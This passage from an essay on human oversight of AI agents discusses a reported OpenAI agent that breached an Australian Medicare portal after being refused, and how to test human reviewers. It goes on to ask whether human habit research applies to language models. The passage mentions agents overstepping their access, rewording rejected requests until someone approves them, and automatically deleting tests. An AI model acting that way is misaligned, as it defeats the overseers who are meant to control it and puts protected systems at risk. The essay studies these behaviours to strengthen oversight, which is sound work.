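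Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts it between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the public mailbox of Services Australia, the government agency responsible, and somebody there read the message the next day. The agency reported the breach to Australia's cyber security centre on 15 September.

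Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach on 12 August, and at least 29 more passed before it told the agency. Immediate detection or immediate reporting alone could still have left the agency waiting for weeks, so useful notice required both. A stop button would have made no difference once the agent had finished.

The agency had missed the breach too. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. None of these reports describes anyone watching the agent and missing the breach, so the case is evidence about delay rather than complacency.

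### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act has a provision on human oversight, Article 14, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
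- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

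*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) identifies several weaknesses in these rules. The organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, but the Act doesn't clearly require the organisation to carry out the oversight measures that the provider designed. Article 14 also assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. An agent may act too fast for that, and if it does something irreversible, there may be no safe state to return to. The rules also won't cover many agents, because they won't count as high-risk.

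For those agents, Article 14 is still a useful checklist, although it is easier to meet formally than in practice. The World Economic Forum article points out that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when they should. Romdenh-Romluc's cyclist was similarly able to brake but still rode the wrong way.

### What the remedies cost

An organisation can test its reviewers the way it tests an automatic monitor, by planting harmful requests among the agent's real ones. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 real requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. In 20 working days they will see about four harmful requests, too few to measure how well they catch them. If the organisation also plants two harmful requests a day and the reviewer catches 30 of the 40, they probably catch between 60% and 86% of requests like these. Waiting for 40 real ones would take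 200 working days, and the organisation might never learn about those the reviewer missed.

Planted errors may be better at measuring reviewers' attention than at restoring it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Planting two errors in every 200 requests raises the error rate to only about 1 in 100, the rate at which Wolfe's participants missed 30%. Planting far more would take up reviewers' time and might damage their trust in the agent, which is why Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures. Reviewers should therefore know that some errors are planted, and learn which ones after they decide. Engineers also have to make sure that approving a planted deletion deletes nothing.

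Asking for approval only when an action could have serious consequences gives reviewers more time for each decision. Reviewing 200 requests for 20 seconds each takes about 67 minutes. If only ten of them matter, reviewers could spend nearly seven minutes on each in the same time. Research on complacency supports this indirectly, because it found that people check less when they have competing tasks. However, somebody has to decide in advance which actions matter. The Medicare agent was looking up public statistics, which a sensible rule might well have classed as routine until the agent was first blocked. Trying to get past a refusal should therefore require approval, however harmless the task.

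Rotating reviewers and giving them breaks can limit fatigue, but each new reviewer has to work out what the agent has been doing. If that takes 15 minutes before every half-hour turn, the organisation pays for 45 minutes of work to get 30 minutes of review. Rotation suits streams of short, separate requests better than one long job, where a new reviewer may lack the understanding that makes review useful.

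Rejection rates are easy to record but hard to interpret. If a reviewer used to reject 5% of requests and now rejects 1%, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking. Setting a target for the rate would make it misleading, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting harmless requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance. Rejection rates are more informative when combined with planted errors. If rejections fall but the reviewer still catches most of the planted errors, the agent has probably improved.

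None of these measures keeps up the skills needed to do the work by hand. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't possible. A development team could have its reviewers write some code without the agent each week. This would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The practice also has to include difficult work, since routine exercises won't prepare anyone for an unusual failure.

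### Signs that oversight has become nominal

Oversight is nominal when a person formally approves an agent's actions but no longer affects what happens. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs that an organisation can measure, though most can also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter but approval rates stay the same | Reviewers have learned where to look | See whether they still catch planted errors |
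| Complex requests take no longer to review than simple ones | The complex requests come with better summaries | Compare the summaries with the logs, and review times with the time needed to read the changes |
| Reviewers disagree with the agent less and less | The agent has improved | Have someone else review a sample without seeing the earlier decisions |
| Reviewers ask for no further evidence when the stakes rise | The requests already include enough | Ask a reviewer to explain a recent approval and what would have changed it |

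Some failures of oversight are evident without statistics. Someone who approves a 500-line change in 40 seconds would have had to read more than 12 lines a second. A reviewer who can no longer do a small version of the task alone is poorly equipped to judge a large one. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how much work the agent completes is not independent.

An organisation should also check that rejecting a request stops the agent from taking the action. A tester can ask a reviewer to reject a harmless request and watch what the agent does next. The agent may drop the action, or it may reword the request and resend it until somebody approves it. If the software automatically approves requests that go unanswered for a few minutes, the tester should also leave one unanswered.

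## Judging whether a comparison with human habit holds

A reviewer who approves requests without reading them and a coding agent that reformats files nobody needs may both seem to act from habit. An organisation can use decades of research into human attention to help the reviewer. Before applying research on people to the agent, it needs evidence that the reviewer and the agent are alike in more than their behaviour.

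An overseer doesn't always need that proof. If an agent keeps deleting a folder because of its name, the overseer has a problem whether or not the cause resembles human habit. The comparison matters when the overseer uses human research to predict or correct the agent's behavior, for example by expecting a response to become harder to stop with more practice.

### An anxious chatbot

In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire designed for people. GPT-4 scored in the range for little or no anxiety. When the questions followed a story about a traumatic event, such as a military ambush, its score rose to the range for high anxiety. Adding a relaxation text after the story brought the score partway back down.

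The model may have become anxious and then calmer, but Schulz and Scheuber point out a simpler explanation. Its training text includes psychology textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts of trauma, which describe how people answer such questionnaires after a frightening experience and after relaxing. A model can reproduce this pattern by continuing the text as usual, without any process that resembles anxiety. This explanation can't apply to a rat that stops trying to escape shocks, because rats don't learn from written descriptions of behaviour.

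Even in people, the same response can come from different kinds of learning. Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received shocks after seeing it, another watched somebody else receive them, and the third was only told to expect a shock. All three groups showed the same fear response in their skin when they could see the face clearly. When the face appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, only the first two groups still responded.

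### Three things to show

Under the standard Schulz and Scheuber propose, a claim that a machine's state corresponds to a human psychiatric process must pass three tests.

First, the machine's history must have caused the change. Experimenters can check this by comparing the machine with an otherwise identical copy without that history. They need many runs of each, because replies vary at random. They should also find out whether the history changed what the machine can do or what it tends to do, since they can't learn either from a questionnaire score alone.

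Second, the experimenters must rule out explanations that involve no shared process. To test whether training text could explain a result, they can ask models from other developers to predict it. If those models get the direction and size of the change right, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study, and three models from other developers predicted both the rise and the fall. GPT-4 might still have had something like anxiety, since a model with such a state could have given the same answers.

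This method needs a text that the predicting models can read, so it doesn't work when training has changed the weights. Experimenters can then use a "told copy", a copy of the model that hasn't had this training but is given the training examples in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, reading a description may be enough to explain the result. Experimenters also have to consider whether the model is playing a character, or whether the answer format has distorted its score.

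Third, the result must fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals. Schulz and Scheuber's example is learned helplessness. In the 1960s, Seligman and Maier found that dogs exposed to shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The dogs may have learned that their actions made no difference, as psychologists thought for decades, or passivity may be the normal reaction to prolonged shock, a reaction that animals learn to suppress when they have control. Both theories predict passive animals, so more examples of passivity couldn't show which is right.

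Amat and colleagues ran an experiment that could distinguish between two explanations of helplessness. They silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness is learned, these rats should not have been passive later, because they had experienced control. If control works by suppressing passivity through that part of the brain, they should have been passive anyway. The next day, they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

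This third part is particularly hard to meet for a language model, because the model's training text may describe the results that each theory predicts. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that their standard may reject genuine likenesses, and nobody has measured how often it does. A claim that fails the standard is therefore unproven, but not necessarily false.

### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied the standard to 43 published studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them. No study met all three parts. Eleven fully met the first part. Another 25 partly met it, usually because they compared identical copies but measured only a score or an output. The other seven had no suitable comparison.

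None of the studies of machines trained on text tested whether the training text could explain the result. In 13 of the 43, the study's own data supported an explanation that involved no process shared by humans and machines. In 12 of those 13, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

No study fully met the third part either. Schulz and Scheuber write that three studies tested a named theory against its rivals, but in their table they rate eight as partly meeting this requirement. One of the three was Schulz's experiment with pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This is good evidence that its history mattered, but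 Schulz didn't run a told copy.

The exact counts are tentative because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rated the studies independently, but no person checked the ratings. The two models placed 41 of the 43 studies in the same overall class, though they agreed less about alternative explanations. Some of the studies were also not meant to model a human process. AI safety researchers, for example, may only want to know whether a model behaves dangerously, which doesn't require meeting the third part.

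### The Stroop result under the same standard

Schulz and Scheuber wrote the standard for psychiatry, but it can also be applied to the Stroop task. When the word and the colour label conflicted, the models tested by Hou and colleagues gave the word they should have ignored about nine times as often as people did. One possible explanation is that training has made reading the word a strong response in models, as years of reading have in people.

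The study doesn't meet the first part, because Hou and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training. They showed that conflict causes errors, but not that practice made the word hard to ignore. Wang comes closer, finding that stronger word associations usually predict more interference, but measured those associations in finished models instead of creating them through training. Interference was also lower in the five instruction-tuned models, after allowing for size and other factors. Later training may therefore reduce interference, but this doesn't show what produced it.

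*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found interference in some models but not in others, using a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people pair words with categories. It left the link between interference and training to later research.

The second part isn't met either, because nobody has had independent models predict the result, and Hou and colleagues didn't check whether their test materials had appeared in the training text of the models they tested. Still, imitation of human results seems unlikely to explain such a large effect. Published accounts of the Stroop task describe people who slow down but mostly answer correctly, so a model imitating them should make few errors.

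The format of the task is a more serious problem. People have had far more practice reading words than naming ink colors, but in the version for models, the right and wrong answers are both text. It isn't obvious why a model would have had more practice with one than the other. A model that answers wrongly may instead have misunderstood which one the instruction meant, and success on items where the two match can't rule that out.

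Hou and colleagues also didn't set out to do what the third part requires, which is to test theories of the human effect against each other. One theory is that the more practised response interferes with the less practised one. In 1988, MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. At first the ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but after 20 days of practice the shape interfered with naming the ink colour.

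Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, attributes more of the Stroop effect to the task itself. Participants have to prepare colour names as answers, and in many experiments the word gives the right answer half the time, so reading it often helps. The effect often shrinks or disappears when people press keys instead of speaking, and it grows when more of the words match their ink.

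#### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether practice causes the interference in a model, experimenters could train copies of one open-weight model on invented items that no existing text describes:

1. Give each item two made-up features, such as a "dax" shape and a "wup" border, and assign an answer to each feature.
2. Train one copy mostly to answer by shape, another mostly by border, and a third equally on both. Give further copies different amounts of practice.
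3. Test every copy on items whose features call for different answers. Ask for the border in some tests and the shape in others, and vary which feature comes first.
4. Give an untrained copy the training examples in its context, after checking on a separate task that it can learn from such examples.
5. Repeat the test with different shares of matching items earlier in the conversation.

If practice is responsible, the copy trained on shapes should often answer by shape when asked for the border, and the copy trained on borders should make the opposite mistake. More practice should make both mistakes more common. If all the copies favour whichever feature comes first, the format is a better explanation. If the errors depend on how often the irrelevant feature has recently given the right answer, but hardly at all on training, the result would favour Hommel's theory.

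Suppose the copy trained on shapes gets 30% of the conflicting border questions wrong and the evenly trained copy gets 5% wrong. If the untrained copy that has read the examples also gets about 30% wrong, the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of reading the examples. If the untrained copy gets only 6% wrong, training probably had an effect beyond that of reading the examples.

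Even a clear result in favour of practice would show only that practice is enough to produce the errors in that model. It wouldn't prove that people work the same way, or that practice caused the errors Hou and colleagues found.

### Where people and trained systems differ

Some differences between people and trained systems affect almost every comparison with human habit, and several make the systems easier to study or control than people.

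| | People | Trained systems | Consequence for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | Usually the person with the habit | An overseer outside the system | Measure whether the overseer's wishes change the behaviour, because good self-control in the system may work against them |
| Copying | Nobody can copy a person | Engineers can make exact copies | Compare a changed copy with an unchanged one, and expect copies in use to share the same faults |
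| Resetting | Experience can't simply be removed | A new conversation clears the context but not the weights | Restart an agent to remove a fault in its context, and also clear any notes it reads when it starts |
| Rerunning | A person remembers the first attempt | Testers can replay a saved job with one event changed | Find out which event matters, using many runs if the model chooses tokens at random |
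| Effort and fatigue | Attention is limited, and people tire | There is no clear counterpart | Test long jobs and extra tasks directly, and don't expect a rest to help |
| Automatic and deliberate behaviour | These may depend on partly separate brain systems | One set of weights produces both | Don't treat written reasoning as an independent check, and test both kinds of output after retraining |

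Effort is especially hard to compare between people and models. Psychologists often measure how much attention a process needs by giving people a second task. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method with models, asking them to remember three words, count how often "the" appears, or multiply 34 by 26 without showing the calculation. Worse performance on the main task may not mean that the model is overloaded, because the second task also lengthens the prompt and adds something to the required answer, and either change could cause mistakes. The three words also stay in the model's context, whereas a person can forget them while doing something else.

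Automatic and deliberate behaviour share one set of weights, which also makes it difficult to remove an automatic response without affecting deliberate behaviour. A developer can't assume that a model contains a separate "habit" part to switch off. Retraining a coding agent to stop automatically deleting tests, for example, may also change its written reasoning about tests.

### Whether people have two kinds of action

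The comparison also assumes that people's willed actions are distinct from their habitual ones. Hommel thinks almost every action is both. In his view, a person's goals prepare a set of possible responses, which then compete automatically. A practised response often wins because it is fast and easy, and people usually want to act quickly and without much effort.

In one experiment, people pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle, regardless of where it appeared. When they already knew which colour went with which key, a circle on the left produced brain activity that prepared the left hand, even if the right key was correct. This activity was absent when the circle appeared before they had been told the rule. The apparently automatic response depended on having a task to prepare for.

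Mistakes in the Stroop task also tend to fit the task. Someone answering with keys may press the key for the colour the word names, but is very unlikely to read the word aloud, even though reading it aloud is the more practised response.

Hommel also doubts that devaluation tests can separate goals from habits. Someone who is full of popcorn may keep eating because they like its smell or want to join in with friends. The experimenter has removed only one of the reasons for eating it.

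In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) object to theories that explain all behaviour by goals. No result can prove such a theory wrong, because somebody can always suggest another goal that the experiment didn't rule out. They also point to direct tests in which habits didn't depend on hidden goals.

Hommel had anticipated the first objection. He said it would count against his theory if people said "red" on seeing the word "RED" when they had no task involving words or colours. But a wish to act quickly and easily is so common that researchers could use it to explain many results after the fact. To test the theory fairly, they would have to specify the relevant goals before the experiment.

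Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) give the best reply to Hommel in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*. They agree with him that a division into two neat systems is too simple, but argue that habit is still a useful concept because several features of automaticity tend to appear together when people repeat an action in the same way. They also think the evidence supports a kind of memory that links cues to responses and is relatively insensitive to goals.

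Goals and habits can also work together. As Melnikoff and colleagues describe it, *Hierarchical Action Control* gives an account in which a person may decide to make tea, and putting the teabag in the pot then automatically leads to pouring the water. The decision is goal-directed, but the person carries out the steps by habit.

The experiments on response time don't settle the dispute. Hardwick and colleagues found that old responses often won when people had to answer quickly, but Hommel would expect this too, because a fast response has an advantage under time pressure. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis, places responses on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control. This view seems the safest for now. Repetition can make behaviour less responsive to its outcome, but researchers have no reliable way to classify every action as either habitual or goal-directed.

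### Borrowed tests that still work

An overseer can still use most tests borrowed from habit research by treating them as measurements of behaviour. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) describes an experiment in which people pressed keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of which earned points. People kept pressing for some fruits that had lost their value, which looked like habit, but they changed their behaviour when the points themselves lost value.

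An assessor can report how strongly a behaviour depends on a cue and how strongly it depends on an outcome, without deciding whether it is really a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* recommends a similar distinction. Suppose a coding agent reformats 95% of untidy files and 5% of tidy ones, and these figures hardly change when the agent is told that another program will overwrite its formatting. Its behaviour depends strongly on untidiness and very little on whether the formatting will last. The assessor can report both findings even if the agent has some unknown reason for tidying files.

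Tests that set an instruction against a familiar cue are also useful even if the comparison with human habit fails. Comparing results for neutral and conflicting folder names still measures how much the names interfere with the instruction. Testing a retrained agent in its old setting shows whether the unwanted behaviour returns there, even if nothing inside the agent resembles the two competing memories that psychologists infer in animals.

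Stop tests can be used on AI systems to count what an agent does after a stop request, but not to calculate a hidden "stopping time". Tests that use a second task to measure mental effort can show only how that extra task affects an AI system's performance.

A finding about human habit can be useful even while psychologists disagree about its explanation. In 2011, Neal and colleagues found that people who regularly ate popcorn at the cinema would eat stale popcorn there even though they disliked it, but not in a laboratory room while watching music videos. This may be because the cinema triggers a habit, or because popcorn is part of what regular visitors enjoy about going. Either way, changing the setting changed what people did. An overseer can try a similar change on an AI agent without settling the dispute, but has to measure whether it works on that agent.
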